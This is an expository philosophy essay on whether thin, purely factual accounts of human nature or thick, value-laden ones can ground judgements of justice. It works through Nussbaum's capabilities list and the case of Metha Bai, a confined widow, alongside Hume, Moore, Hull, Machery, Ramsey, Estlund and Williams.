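# Thick and Thin Accounts of Human Nature as a Basis for Human Values

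## What makes an account of human nature thick or thin

An account of human nature describes what human beings are like, or what makes them human. It is thin when it states only facts about them, such as the species they belong to or the traits most of them share. It is thick when its content depends partly on value judgements about what matters in a human life. The difference matters because people appeal to human nature when they argue about how a society should treat its members. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature*, some people think human nature rules out a broadly egalitarian society, others think ethics has to start from prior knowledge of it, and others think that merely using the concept does harm.

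The philosopher Martha Nussbaum opens the first essay in *Sex and Social Justice* (1999) with the words of Metha Bai, a young widow in Rajasthan, India: "I may die, but still I cannot go out." Alan Ryan describes her circumstances in *Cultural Perversions*, a review of the book. Work is available and she is able to do it, but women of her caste may not work outside the home, and her own relatives will beat her if she tries. She lives off a small plot that her elderly father travels a hundred miles to plough, and when he dies she and her children may well die too. Salon (1999) reports that she has four children and describes her options as slow starvation or beatings.

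Most readers will think that somebody wrongs this woman, but it is hard to explain why. Her community's standards don't explain it, since they keep her indoors. Her own wishes help more, because on Ryan's reading she plainly wants the choice between starving by tradition and doing something about it. But people want many things that nobody owes them, and another widow raised under the same custom might not want to go out. Someone who says that the custom wrongs both women, as human beings, seems to need a view of what human beings are. Kay Mathiesen, another reviewer of Nussbaum's book, argues more generally that a liberal who holds that cultures shape people's values, and still wants to call some cultural arrangements unjust, must rely on a view of human nature that limits which arrangements can be just.

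A view that explains why Metha Bai is wronged must meet three requirements. First, it must apply to her whatever her sex or caste, or her relatives could reply that women like her have a nature and a place of their own. Second, it must identify something that she lacks and that matters. If only food mattered, a charity could put everything right by leaving grain at her door while she stayed inside. Anyone who thinks this would leave part of the wrong in place must believe that earning a living, or deciding how to live, matters too. Third, it must explain why her lack gives her a claim on other people, since a drought can also starve a widow without wronging her. Facts about the human species can meet the first requirement. They can meet part of the second, since humans die without food, and on the face of it, none of the third.

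### How values enter, and from which standpoint

In *Introduction Feminism and International Development*, Nussbaum describes women who hold a taxing job and also do all the housework. They have few chances to play or to cultivate their imagination, and fewer chances than men to live free from fear. She concludes that "unequal social and political circumstances give women unequal human capabilities". A capability here is a real opportunity to do or be something. Part of this conclusion is empirical, since a survey can measure who has free time. But everybody lacks countless opportunities, most of which nobody would record. Calling these particular ones human capabilities selects them as opportunities that a human life ought to include, and that selection makes the account thick.

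Selecting certain traits would not by itself make an account of human nature thick. A biologist can also pick a few traits out of thousands because they explain something about the organism, while taking no view on whether a life without them goes badly.

Accounts of human nature also differ in how people arrive at them. People reach an external account by observing humans as a scientist might observe bonobos, and an internal account by reflecting on their own lives and values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes nearly the same distinction between the perspective of the scientific observer and that of the participant, who asks what it is like to live as a human being now. Both external and internal accounts can be thick or thin, as four claims about the capacity to reason show.

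| | External | Internal |
|---|---|---|
| Thin | Most adult humans can draw inferences and plan ahead. | When we decide what to do, we find ourselves weighing reasons. |
| Thick | An adult human who cannot reason is a defective example of its kind, as an oak with weak roots is. | A life that leaves someone no chance to reason about how to live is less than fully human. |

An account of human nature from the inside need not supply values, though this is easy to miss because debates about justice mostly set thin external accounts against thick internal ones. According to the encyclopedia's entry, even from the participant's perspective, a capacity's central role in human life does not automatically give it authority over what anyone should do. Metha Bai, for example, weighs hunger against a beating. Seen from the inside, her reasoning is grim and competent, which shows that she fully has the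 capacity to reason but does not settle what her relatives owe her.

The old slogan that human beings are rational animals can express any of the claims in the table, which may be one reason it has lasted. Aristotle counted slaves as human but denied that they had any faculty of deliberation, so he can hardly have thought that every human shares it. In his ethics, reason is a standard for living well. Readers who confuse this standard with a trait that all humans share will think that a biological fact establishes how they should live.

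### Other uses of the words

"Thick" and "thin" have several other uses in philosophy, one of which is almost the opposite of the use here. Bernard Williams introduced the phrase "thick concept" in 1985 for ideas such as treachery, brutality and courage, which both evaluate and describe. "Cruel" is a standard example, since it condemns an act and also describes roughly what the act was like. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* contrasts these with thin concepts like *good* and *wrong*, which evaluate but describe very little. A thin concept in Williams's sense is therefore close to pure evaluation, whereas a thin account of human nature contains no evaluation. Thick accounts do tend to use thick concepts, since it is hard to say what matters in a life without words like "humiliating" or "free".

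Williams adapted the phrase from "thick description", a term the anthropologist Clifford Geertz had borrowed from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. For Ryle, a thick description identifies an action by the intentions, desires and beliefs behind it. A thin description of Metha Bai is that she is a woman staying inside a house, while a thick one is that she is a widow keeping a rule of her caste, afraid of her family and worried about her children. Neither description has to judge the rule. An ethnographer can fill a book with thick description and still produce an account that is thin in the sense that concerns human nature.

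John Rawls's "thin theory of the good", from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), is a theory of value from the start, and it is thin because it assumes few values. It assumes only that people have reason to want certain all-purpose goods, such as liberties, opportunities and income, whatever else they want. This lets them choose principles of justice without first agreeing on how to live. Nussbaum had Rawls in mind when she called her own position a "thick vague theory of the good". The words change meaning again in global ethics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* uses "thick" for a full conception of the good rooted in a particular context and "thin" for a set of universal norms, and lists Nussbaum among the theorists who want both.

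### Getting from facts to a verdict

The standard reason for doubting that a thin account could condemn anything comes from David Hume, whom philosophers often read as holding that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines this is-ought gap as the claim that no conceptually valid inference leads from purely descriptive premises to an evaluative conclusion. The reasoning is that the conclusion would have content that appears nowhere in the premises. Suppose someone argues that a custom wrongs Metha Bai because human beings need food and can reason, she is a human being, and the custom keeps her from earning food. A defender of the custom can accept that every premise is true and still reject the conclusion. The argument also needs an evaluative premise, such as "no custom should keep a human being from the means of staying alive".

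That extra premise can be part of the account of human nature, which makes the account thick, or a separate moral principle, which leaves the account thin. If it is separate, the condemnation comes from the principle, and the account only determines whom the principle covers.

Philippa Foot denied that there is a gap between description and evaluation. She thought that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect cannot consistently deny that it is rude. Since "rude" is a word of criticism, the description yields an evaluation. R. M. Hare replied that the same reasoning would force people to take on attitudes they reject. He used ethnic slurs as examples, but words such as "lewd" and "blasphemous" also illustrate the point. Someone who does not share the values behind "blasphemous" can accept every fact about what a speaker said and still decline to use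 the word. Foot's defenders can fairly answer that declining to use a word does not make a statement containing it false. If someone hates the word "prune" and insists on "dried plum", it is still true that the fruit is a prune.

If Foot is right, critics of the custom might be able to establish that the beatings are cruel just by describing them. But its defenders have thick words too, such as "chaste" or "modest" for a widow who stays indoors, and descriptions may entail their evaluations as well. So even if Foot's argument works, it leaves open whose evaluative vocabulary should govern the case.

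In his work on thick concepts, John McDowell argued that an outsider who did not grasp the point of calling people chaste could not predict how insiders would apply the word to new cases. Williams thought that an anthropologist has to grasp that point at least in imagination. If so, someone who records only behaviour may fail even to describe the rule that confines Metha Bai. A person can understand a value in this way without endorsing it.

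People often run the is-ought gap together with the naturalistic fallacy, a phrase from G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). Hume's point concerns inference, and Moore's concerns definition. Moore thought it a mistake to define "good" as any natural property, such as being pleasant or being highly evolved, because one can always ask sensibly whether a thing with that property is good. Take the proposal that "good for human beings" just means "typical of human beings". Enforcing custom by violence may be fairly typical of human beings, and the question whether it is good stays wide open. Moore's test is weaker than it looks, since people could once sensibly ask whether water was H2O, and it was. It still works against anyone who claims that the definition is obvious from the meaning of the words. (In everyday argument "naturalistic fallacy" often means something cruder, the assumption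 that whatever is natural is good.)

Nussbaum's account avoids both problems because she never tries to derive values from biology. She calls her conception of human nature "internal and evaluative", and ethical deliberation decides which features belong to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises an awkward question for this account: if ethical judgement decides what belongs to human nature, what does the concept of human nature add?

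### Classifying, explaining, evaluating

Nussbaum calls her view "Aristotelian essentialism". The word "essentialism" causes a good deal of confusion, since many writers use "essentialist" only as an accusation. An essence can serve at least three purposes. It can classify, as the property that is necessary and sufficient for an organism to count as human. It can explain, as the inner feature that accounts for what humans are typically like. Having atomic number 79 does both for gold, since it makes something gold and accounts for its yellow colour. An essence can also evaluate, as a standard for how a human life should go. Applied to reason, the classifying claim is that a creature without it isn't human, the explaining claim is that it accounts for much else in human behaviour, and the evaluating claim is that people ought to be rational, or that others ought to enable them to be.

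An objection to one of these claims may not affect the others. Evolutionary biology seriously challenges the idea that a shared inner property determines which species an organism belongs to, but it does not directly threaten a standard for a good human life that nobody derived from biology. The evaluating claim carries a separate risk, because people can come to use such a standard as a test of who counts as human.

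A debate in Helsinki in the late 1980s, at a research institute of the United Nations University, concerned human nature in the evaluative sense. Times Higher Education's *Customs that can kill women* (1996) describes it as a dispute between cultural relativists and essentialists. One relativist regretted that the cult of Sitala Devi, a goddess to whom people prayed for protection from smallpox, had disappeared once the British introduced vaccination. Nussbaum, an essentialist, argued that poverty alone does not explain why so many women die early, because in times of scarcity custom often determines who eats and who sees a doctor. The essentialists' book, UNU-WIDER's *Women, Culture, and Development*, opens its case material with a chapter by Martha Chen on women's right to employment in India and Bangladesh. The two sides disagreed about whether any standard for human lives holds across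 cultures, which they could debate without a theory of what makes an organism *Homo sapiens*.

### The dilemma

Mari Mikkola, a philosopher at the University of Amsterdam, describes the resulting problem in *Humanist Feminism and Dehumanization*, on the Blog of the APA. An account that includes values gives grounds to condemn what happens to Metha Bai, but it will typically persuade only people who already accept those values. An account limited to biological or genetic universals covers everyone but, as Louise Antony argues, has no self-evident ethical implications. Either way, our understanding of humanity will be "too normative or not normative enough", so Mikkola starts from dehumanizing treatment and leaves "human being" undefined.

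In this dilemma, thin accounts are faulted for giving no support to the verdict, and thick accounts for giving support that fails to convince. But a claim can be true, and even well supported, while Metha Bai's relatives go on rejecting it. How serious the second complaint is therefore depends on whether an account of human nature has only to justify criticism of the custom or also to persuade the people who enforce it. Designers of value-learning systems, meaning AI systems that infer what people value from their behaviour, judgements or statements, face the same question, because a complete record of Metha Bai staying indoors does not settle whether she values staying in or fears a beating. To settle this, a designer has to bring in some view of what matters to her from outside the record.

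## Human nature as the sciences describe it

Many philosophers of biology have doubted that there is any human nature for a thin account to describe. This doubt comes mainly from David Hull. In *On Human Nature*, Hull (1986) argued that natural selection needs a population whose members differ, so variation is part of what a species is, and no fixed set of traits is likely to run through all of its members. If living humans do happen to share some traits, Hull thought, that is largely an evolutionary accident, and an ethics based on those traits rests on "historical happenstance".

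Even a trait that all humans and no other animals had would not be what makes them human, because an animal belongs to its species by ancestry. Kronfeldner, Roughley and Toepfer (2014), in *Recent Work on Human Nature*, contrast species in this respect with chemical elements, since gold is gold wherever it came from. They add that no gene occurs in every member of a species and nowhere else. Ramsey (2023), in *Human Nature*, pictures a tree with several kinds of fruit grafted onto it, where a small round fruit on the pear branch is still a pear. In the same way, someone who never speaks or walks is as human as anyone else.

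Ramsey reduces Hull's argument that humans have no nature to two premises: the human species has no essence, and natures are essences. Hull also had a political doubt. He asked why people must all be essentially the same to have human rights, and he intended to remain suspicious of the idea of human nature until someone told him. His question has some force because, if the capacity for language gave people their rights, a child who never acquired language would have none. Most believers in human rights would reject that theory before they denied the child's rights. Rights may still need a basis, but a trait that is common among humans and unique to them seems a strange place to look for it.

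A few philosophers reject the first premise. They infer a hidden inner essence from how alike humans are, although, as Kronfeldner and colleagues reply, common ancestry already explains the likeness. Others accept Hull's conclusion and would retire the phrase "human nature". That seems premature, since several sciences generalise about humans with some success. A better reply is to deny that natures are essences. Someone who calls lions aggressive by nature doesn't mean that a placid lion isn't a lion. Several philosophers of science give this reply, but they disagree about what should replace essences.

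### Traits, life histories and development

Machery (2008), in *A Plea for Human Nature*, makes the smallest change. He defines human nature as the traits that most humans have because of how their species evolved, such as walking on two legs, being able to speak and fearing sudden noises. He compares a description of these traits to a field guide for birds. A trait can be part of human nature even if some humans lack it and other animals have it.

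Machery's account excludes two kinds of trait from human nature. The first is traits that differ by sex, because they are not common to most humans. If men and women had evolved different psychologies of mating, neither psychology would belong to human nature. The second is traits that people merely learn, however common they are. Nearly everyone believes that water is wet, but they believe it because they have touched water. One objection is that evolution helps to cause this belief, since nobody could learn that water is wet without an evolved sense of touch. Machery answers that the belief has no evolutionary history of its own, because it is not a modified version of some older trait. Human shame, by contrast, probably is a modified version of an emotion in the last common ancestors of humans and great apes. Machery allows no normative use of the list of traits that make up human nature,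 and he thinks there is nothing wrong with lacking one of them.

Ramsey (2017), in *What Is Human Nature For?*, objects that limiting human nature to traits most humans share leaves out menopause, which only a minority go through but which is one of the more interesting things about the species. Machery answers pragmatically that the social sciences already dwell on differences and someone should track similarities, though he admits to being strongly attracted to a more inclusive definition. The exclusion is a handicap for arguments about justice, because it also applies to pregnancy, and a list of what can injure human beings would be inadequate without death in childbirth.

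Ramsey defines human nature as the pattern that traits form across all the possible lives of the humans now alive, instead of sorting traits into those that belong to human nature and those that don't. Each person could have lived many different lives, and traits would have appeared in some order in each. Ramsey describes the pattern with two quantities. The pervasiveness of an earlier trait is how commonly it occurs in those lives. The robustness of its link to a later trait is the conditional probability P(later trait | earlier trait). Swallowing cyanide has low pervasiveness, but its link to a quick death has a robustness close to 1. Smoking is more pervasive, and its link to lung cancer is much less robust. Because Ramsey counts possible lives, dying of cyanide is part of human nature even when nobody is swallowing any.

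This account includes every human trait, common or rare, inherited or learned, but excludes the lives of distant ancestors and descendants. Ramsey also rejects attempts to derive norms from biology. In a sense, a heart ought to pump blood, because hearts that did so helped ancestors survive and reproduce. But Ramsey points out that such purposes belong to parts of organisms. Natural selection gives a whole human being no such purpose, though a worker ant may have one within its colony. He still allows facts about human nature in moral arguments, provided the arguments also contain normative premises.

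Stotz and Griffiths, in *A Developmental Systems Account of Human Nature*, attribute the patterns that Ramsey describes to the whole system from which a human life develops: genes, the epigenetic factors that act alongside them, and a "developmental niche" of resources outside the body, such as parents, tools and language. Human babies are so immature at birth that much of their brain development happens afterward, in other people's care. Trying to find human nature by subtracting upbringing would therefore be like trying to find an ant's real nature by raising its egg without a nest. The ant would die, or the result would have no biological meaning.

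This account includes almost everything that shapes a human life, and Kronfeldner and colleagues doubt that so inclusive a concept is useful to science. Stotz and Griffiths reply that development is complicated and that nobody has to study the whole system at once. Their account still has content because it specifies which outcomes people cannot reach from which starting points. They don't label any outcome unnatural, and like Ramsey, they don't treat human nature as a standard for how people should be. They observe that philosophers who do want such a standard, including neo-Aristotelians, don't derive it from biology.

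### What the facts can do

None of these accounts offers a standard for human lives, but arguments about justice also depend on facts about what injures people. Ramsey's account suits this purpose best, since an injury typically involves a robust link between something that happens to a person and a worse condition that follows. Stotz and Griffiths add that the cause may be something missing from the environment, such as food or care, as easily as something in the body.

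Facts can also undermine a bad defence of a custom. If Metha Bai's relatives said that women cannot manage paid work, her own ability to do it would prove them wrong. They might instead say that women have always kept to the house and that nobody can change what is natural, which is harder to test. Stotz and Griffiths trace this kind of reasoning to a folk theory in which a natural trait is at once typical of its kind, hard to change and there for a purpose. But a trait can have any one of these properties without the others. Research they review suggests that people who hear a genetic explanation of a trait tend to think it is harder to change, discount its other causes and see the members of a group as more alike. False claims about women's nature may therefore persuade people more easily than the evidence warrants, which is a practical reason to get the biology right.

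There are limits to this. If relatives say that a widow belongs at home whatever her abilities, no study of women could refute them. And if someone defends equal treatment on the grounds that groups don't differ, a later study might find a difference. Hull's question helps with this second problem, because if people don't need to be the same to have rights, finding a difference doesn't take any rights away.

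### Whether human nature limits justice

Critics of socialism have long said that human beings are too selfish for it. Their argument relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can", which means that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, accepts the principle for the sake of argument and even grants that humans are selfish by nature, but he denies that this refutes a theory of justice. He uses "human nature" to mean only the limits on what humans can bring themselves to do, leaving aside biological needs such as oxygen, which no political philosopher ignores.

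A prediction that people won't do something doesn't free them from a duty to do it, but being unable to do it does. Nobody, for example, has a duty to stay awake for four days. The case is harder when a person can't summon the will to act but nothing else stops her. Estlund counts her as able to act, because he thinks people can do whatever they would tend to succeed at if they tried and didn't give up.

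Estlund gives the example of Bill, who dumps his household rubbish by the road. Bill wishes he had more willpower, but he is too selfish to bring himself to wrap the rubbish and put it out properly. It would be silly to conclude that he may go on dumping it. Now suppose Nina makes the same plea, then Kim, and so on until all of humanity has made it. Each of them deserves the same answer as Bill, so the incapacity is no excuse even if everyone shares it. Estlund says the same of men who cannot stand to be at a business meeting with a woman. Even if their feeling were part of human nature, excluding women from economic power would be unjust. It follows that even if Metha Bai's relatives truly could not bring themselves to let a widow work, that would not mean she has no claim to work.

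Some natural attachments seem to limit what justice can require. Plato wanted parents to surrender their infants to communal care, and many people would reject this because parents could not bear it. Estlund thinks this is the wrong reason. If partiality towards one's children were excusable because it is natural, cruelty would be equally excusable if it were natural. A defender of parents has to argue that their partiality is reasonable, and that argument would work even if the feeling were rare.

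Facts about motivation matter again when a society chooses its institutions. Estlund's main example is Joseph Carens's scheme, in which everyone works to earn as much as they can before tax and the state then makes incomes equal. Estlund agrees that it would be foolish to set up the scheme if people would slack off, but says the theory requires society both to set it up and to comply with it. He compares this to a professor who ought to agree to review a book and then write the review. If the professor is certain never to write it, perhaps he ought not to agree, but he is still failing in his duty to do both.

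The argument is convincing about selfishness and bigotry, but less so as a claim about every human motive. Estlund's definition of ability works poorly for people who can't even try. A woman in a coma might well stand up if she tried and kept trying, but it is odd to say that she can. He also allows that phobias, addictions and compulsions might cancel a duty, but he sets them aside and assumes that no incapacity in human nature is of that kind. If phobias differ from Bill's laziness in how much control a person has, a natural incapacity beyond anyone's control might also cancel a duty.

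Rawls's theory is a more direct challenge because it derives principles of justice from an imagined agreement, and people could not honestly agree to a principle if they knew that human nature would stop them complying with it. Estlund replies by supposing that talented people naturally resented anyone less talented who was equally well off, so much that equal institutions broke down. On Rawls's method, perfect justice would then give more to the talented. Estlund thinks a society might have to make this concession but should not call it justice. Readers who think that principles of justice exist to regulate actual societies will probably find this objection less damaging than he does.

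### An argument with its premises showing

Starving children stunts their growth and ruins their health, and this, in a remark that Stotz and Griffiths quote from an earlier book by Kim Sterelny and Griffiths, is "one reason not to starve them". It sounds like a moral conclusion drawn straight from biology. Suppose that a government abolishes a food subsidy and a critic argues as follows:

1. Malnutrition stunts children's growth.
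2. This policy causes malnutrition among children.
3. So this policy stunts children's growth.
4. A government acts wrongly when it stunts children's growth, if it could avoid doing so and has no good enough reason.
5. This government could avoid it and has no good enough reason.
6. So this policy is wrong.

Premise 1 is a fact about human development, and premise 2 is a matter for economists and doctors. Together they establish premise 3, but someone could accept premise 3 without objecting to what it describes. Premise 4 is the moral premise. A simpler version, that any policy which stunts children is wrong, would condemn a government during a famine even if all its options left some children hungry. This is why premise 4 has conditions and why the argument needs premise 5, which is partly factual and partly a judgement about what counts as a good enough reason.

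The critic can replace "stunts" with "leaves children shorter than they would have been with more food". This avoids suggesting that the children fall short of a height they should have reached, which could seem to contain the verdict already. Premises 1 to 3 remain true, and it becomes more obvious that premise 4 adds something they don't.

This is a defect only if the thin account was meant to condemn policies, and Ramsey and Machery never claimed that a description of the species could do that. Adding premise 4 doesn't weaken the critic's argument much, because hardly any minister will say in public that it is fine to stunt children for no good reason. The minister will deny premise 2 or give a reason. When people already agree on the moral premise, the argument depends largely on the facts, and separating the facts from the moral premise shows which one the minister is disputing. Separating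 them also avoids a danger that Kronfeldner and colleagues report in normative accounts of human nature, which can mark people who lack some valued trait as deficient or less than human.

The separation does have a drawback. Human lives contain many robust links, and a thin account treats the link between hunger and stunting no differently from the one between age and grey hair, so premise 4 has to pick out the one that matters. That premise might also make it irrelevant that the victims are human. If starving a child is wrong because it injures a creature that can suffer, then a similar premise covers many animals, and being human does not itself explain the wrong. Louise Antony's complaint that shared human traits have no self-evident ethical implications is fair if the traits were supposed to explain the wrong on their own.

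The dispute in Metha Bai's case is over the moral premise. If that premise concerned only hunger, a gift of grain would satisfy it. Researchers could measure how confinement affects her health, but her relatives could accept every measurement and still confine her.

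## Human nature as an ethical concept: Nussbaum

Metha Bai's relatives and their critics disagree about a moral premise. Martha Nussbaum proposes building that premise into the account of human nature and defending the account by ethical argument. She was already a scholar of Greek philosophy when she began working with the economist Amartya Sen, who had developed the idea of capabilities to compare how well people live in developing countries. Knoll's *How Aristotelian is Martha Nussbaum's «Aristotelian Social Democracy»?* says this collaboration led her, from the late 1980s, to look for an Aristotelian grounding for Sen's approach. She sets out most of her method in two essays. *Human Functioning and Social Justice* (1992) defends essentialism against cultural relativists, and *Aristotle on Human Nature and the Foundations of Ethics* (1995) defends it against the philosopher Bernard Williams.

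### Survival and recognition

In the 1992 essay, Nussbaum starts from two questions that people already ask outside philosophy. The first is which changes a person can go through and still be living a human life. Families and doctors face this question when a patient's heart is beating but little else of her life remains. The second is what makes us recognize people as human when they live far away or lived long ago, with customs very different from ours.

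A biologist could answer both questions by pointing to ancestry, but Nussbaum wants a different kind of answer. Someone who instructs doctors not to keep him breathing once his mind has gone knows that he would still belong to the human species. He has judged that what remained would not be a life for him, which required him to think about what matters in his life. This is why Nussbaum says that the answers are evaluative from the start, rather than facts about humans with values attached afterwards.

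She relies heavily on myths to answer the question about recognition. In an interview with the journalist Bill Moyers, excerpted in The Marginalian (2026), she said that philosophy has to listen to how people talk about themselves and what matters to them, and that stories are a good way to do this. Greek myths contain many creatures who look more or less human but whom no Greek took for human. The Olympian gods quarrel and fall in love, but they cannot die. The Cyclopes are mostly human in shape, but they have no concern for one another. A listener who would still think a Cyclops was not human if it had two eyes takes some concern for others to be part of a human life. Stories in which a god becomes human, or a human becomes an animal, help with the question about survival, because the audience has to work out what the character could lose and still be human.

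Stories of this kind are good evidence of what the people who tell them believe, but weaker evidence of what humanity believes. Greeks who were horrified by the Cyclopes could still keep slaves. Nussbaum thinks people everywhere draw the boundary in roughly the same place. A handful of Greek examples can make that plausible, but establishing it would require comparing the stories of many societies.

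The answers to the two questions give her a list of features, which she divides into limits, such as hunger and death, and capabilities, such as being able to think or play. Lecture notes on justice from MIT OpenCourseWare (2014) quote her remark that calling capabilities parts of humanness is "to make a very basic sort of evaluation", because it implies that a life without them would lack too much. Limits are harder to evaluate. People struggle against hunger and death, but it is not obvious that they would be better off as Greek gods, with nothing to lose. Nussbaum told Moyers that a good person must always be open to being morally destroyed by something they could not have prevented.

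The most natural objection is that human nature also includes a lot of nasty traits. *Aristotelian Essentialism*, Michael Green's 2008 class notes from Pomona College, mentions aggression and cruelty, and Green can't see why an argument from human nature to ethics should leave them out. He adds that nobody can reply that cruelty is unethical, because the argument was supposed to establish ethical claims, not assume them. This would be a serious problem for anyone who derived values from common traits. Nussbaum doesn't, so she can leave cruelty off her list on the grounds that a life without it lacks nothing worth having. But she can't then cite the list as evidence for that judgement, because she used the judgement to draw up the list.

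Green also doubts that sexual desire belongs on the list. Plenty of people lack it and are no less human, and he suspects that Nussbaum includes it because she opposes the many ways in which societies frustrate it. She could answer that she wants people to have opportunities for sexual satisfaction, which those without the desire are free to ignore. This is a decent defence, but it concedes that the question about survival did not put the item on the list. The same goes for laughter, since a person who never laughed would still be living a human life, if a bleak one. The two questions seem to support a shorter list than the one Nussbaum defends, so she must also be using some other criterion. One candidate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is whether political measures can support or undermine a capacity.

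### A thick and vague list

Nussbaum needs a long list because she thinks a short one cannot guide a government. Rawls's thin theory relied on a few all-purpose goods. In reply, Nussbaum (1988), in *Nature, Function, and Capability*, draws on Aristotle, who saw wealth as a tool. He thought the right amount depended on what it was for, and that too much could get in the way of living well. He criticised Phaleas, a planner who wanted to equalise property, for not asking what property was for. If a court gave Metha Bai the same income as her male relatives, she would have caught up with them when measured by income alone, but she still could not leave the house.

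Nussbaum therefore calls her theory of the good thick, because it covers the ends of human life in every area. The list has changed over the years. By the end of the 1990s it had ten entries, each of which describes something that people should be able to have or do:

- **Life:** to live to a normal age.
- **Bodily health:** to have adequate food and shelter, among other things.
- **Bodily integrity:** to move about freely and be safe from violence.
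- **Senses, imagination and thought:** to use them in ways that education has developed.
- **Emotions:** to love and grieve without crippling fear.
- **Practical reason:** to form a view of what is good and plan one's life by it.
- **Affiliation:** to live with and for others, and to have their respect.
- **Other species:** to live in some relation to animals, plants and nature.
- **Play:** to laugh and enjoy oneself.
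- **Control over one's environment:** to take part in politics, hold property and seek work on equal terms.

(The 1992 version had separate entries for avoiding pointless pain and for living one's own life and nobody else's.)

The custom that confines Metha Bai threatens her life and health. It also denies her free movement, safety from violence, a say in how she lives and the chance to seek work. In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), Nussbaum insists that the elements of a person's quality of life differ in kind and that reducing them to a single metric distorts them. If she is right, a surplus of one capability cannot make up for the lack of another, so no amount of grain could compensate Metha Bai for her confinement.

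The theory is also vague, which Nussbaum regards as a virtue because she would rather be vaguely right than precisely wrong. The entries are outlines for each society to fill in. People everywhere need shelter, but a good house in Finland would be a bad one in Rajasthan. Affiliation might centre on a couple and their children in one place and on a large household or a religious community in another. Nussbaum thinks several ways of filling in an entry can be equally good, and that finding a good one takes detailed knowledge of a place and its history. In *Non-Relative Virtues* she uses a similar idea to argue that cultures can disagree about how to act well in a sphere of life they all share.

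The list's vagueness must have limits, though. Metha Bai's relatives could say that their community provides affiliation by giving a widow a secure place in the home, and practical reason by teaching her to accept it. The list's wording alone does not rule this out. Nussbaum can point out that the list applies to each person separately, so the closeness of the family does not count as one of Metha Bai's capabilities, and that a place she would be beaten for leaving is not an opportunity. That seems to me a sufficient answer in this case.

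Nussbaum's list gives less help with a community that uses no force but raises and educates its girls for life at home. The community's defenders and critics could accept every entry on the list and still disagree about whether the girls' education is good enough. Lisowska sees a tension between Nussbaum's commitment to a list and her sensitivity to pluralism, but thinks Nussbaum can still handle diversity because a model of practical reasoning accompanies the list. If so, much depends on how people reason with the list.

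### Thresholds and choice

The 1992 essay marks two thresholds. A life below the lower one is too impoverished to be a human life at all. A life between the two, like Metha Bai's, is a human life but not a good one, and a government should try to bring everyone above the higher threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later version, from *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), with three thresholds: for a human life, a fully human life and a good human life.

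Because of its lowest threshold, the account that explains what people lack can also leave some people outside its protection, a danger that matters most in cases of severe disability. Nussbaum argues that having human parents is not enough to cross this threshold, and the encyclopedia's example of those who fall below it is anencephalic children, who are born without most of the brain. In her 1988 paper, she finds a similar condition in Aristotle: people can receive what the city distributes only if they already have some undeveloped capability for the functioning in question. (A functioning is something a person does or is, such as eating well or being healthy.) Criticising the treatment of Metha Bai requires only the higher threshold, not the lower one, which comes from the question about survival.

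Above the higher threshold, people may do as they like with their opportunities. In the 1988 paper, Nussbaum finds this idea in Aristotle's statement that the best political arrangement is one in which anyone "might" do best and live a flourishing life. She suggests that the verb leaves room for choice, since the city creates conditions in which people can live well but does not make them do it. She usually illustrates this with fasting and starving. Both people go without food, but the one who fasts could eat. Likewise, a celibate monk has chosen to go without sex and a workaholic has chosen to go without play, whereas a woman who holds a job and does all the housework may have no time to play even if she longs to.

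Nussbaum's reason for this goes beyond a general liking for liberty, because practical reason is itself on the list. A government that forced people to play or pray would damage that capability in order to exercise another. The distinction also helps with the second widow, who does not want to go out. The custom denies both women the opportunity to work, so Nussbaum can criticise it on behalf of both without telling the second widow that she ought to get a job. Children are an exception because some capabilities develop only with use, and a child who never has to read will not become an adult who can choose whether to read.

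### The exchange with Bernard Williams

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams argued that Aristotle's ethics depended on a kind of support that is no longer available. As Nussbaum reads him, Williams takes Aristotle to hold that a neutral observer could discover facts about human nature from outside any ethical outlook, that these facts are not open to dispute in the way ethical claims are, and that they have ethical consequences because they rule out certain ways of living. Williams did not believe that modern science could supply such facts, and the biologists and philosophers of biology who deny that natures set standards would agree.

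Nussbaum replies that Aristotle never meant to base ethics on value-free facts about human nature. Her 1995 essay begins with a passage in which Aristotle says that the best life is self-sufficient, by which he means self-sufficient for a person together with family, friends and fellow citizens, because human beings are political by nature. Nussbaum thinks that "political by nature" is already an ethical judgement. It expresses the belief that a life without other people would lack something we need in order to recognise it as our own. If the phrase stated a plain fact from which Aristotle drew an ethical conclusion, as it appears to, an opponent could deny the fact, or accept it and ask why it should stop anyone from living alone. On her reading, finding out what our nature is and finding out what we most deeply believe to be important are the same inquiry, so Aristotle does not need to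 derive values from facts.

One worry about such an account is that people can put whatever they like into human nature. Nussbaum answers that some of these judgements are not optional, and she gives two arguments that she calls self-validating. One defends practical reason and comes from Plato's *Philebus*. Protarchus claims that he would gladly live a life of nothing but the greatest pleasures. Socrates replies that a life with pleasure and nothing else would be the life of a mollusc. Without memory, Protarchus would not know that he had ever enjoyed himself. Without judgement, he could not tell that he was enjoying himself now, and without the ability to calculate, he could not look forward to enjoying himself later.

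Nussbaum stresses that Socrates asks Protarchus whether he would choose this life for himself. She connects the question with Aristotle's remark that nobody would choose to have every good on condition of becoming something else. The good life for Protarchus must first of all be a life for him, which rules out both the life of a mollusc and the life of a god who is pure intellect. The argument is self-validating because anyone who disputes it has to use practical reason. To defend the life of pleasure, Protarchus must compare two lives and give reasons for preferring one, and so he relies on the very capacity whose importance he denies.

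The other argument is that we are social by nature. The Greeks reflected on what it is to be human partly by going to the theatre, where they sat among their fellow citizens and responded with pity and fear. Nussbaum thinks that anyone who takes part in this has already affirmed that living with others matters, and that nobody can reject this conclusion without withdrawing from the way of life that includes the theatre. This seems the weaker of the two arguments, if only because one can read a tragedy alone.

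The argument about reason shows that nobody can argue against practical reason without using it, but it does not show that a good human life must include practical reason. People can use something without regarding it as part of a good life. A manager who plans carefully for a retirement in which she never plans anything again is not contradicting herself. In the same way, Protarchus could reason his way to the conclusion that the mollusc has the better life, using reason only as a means to a life without it.

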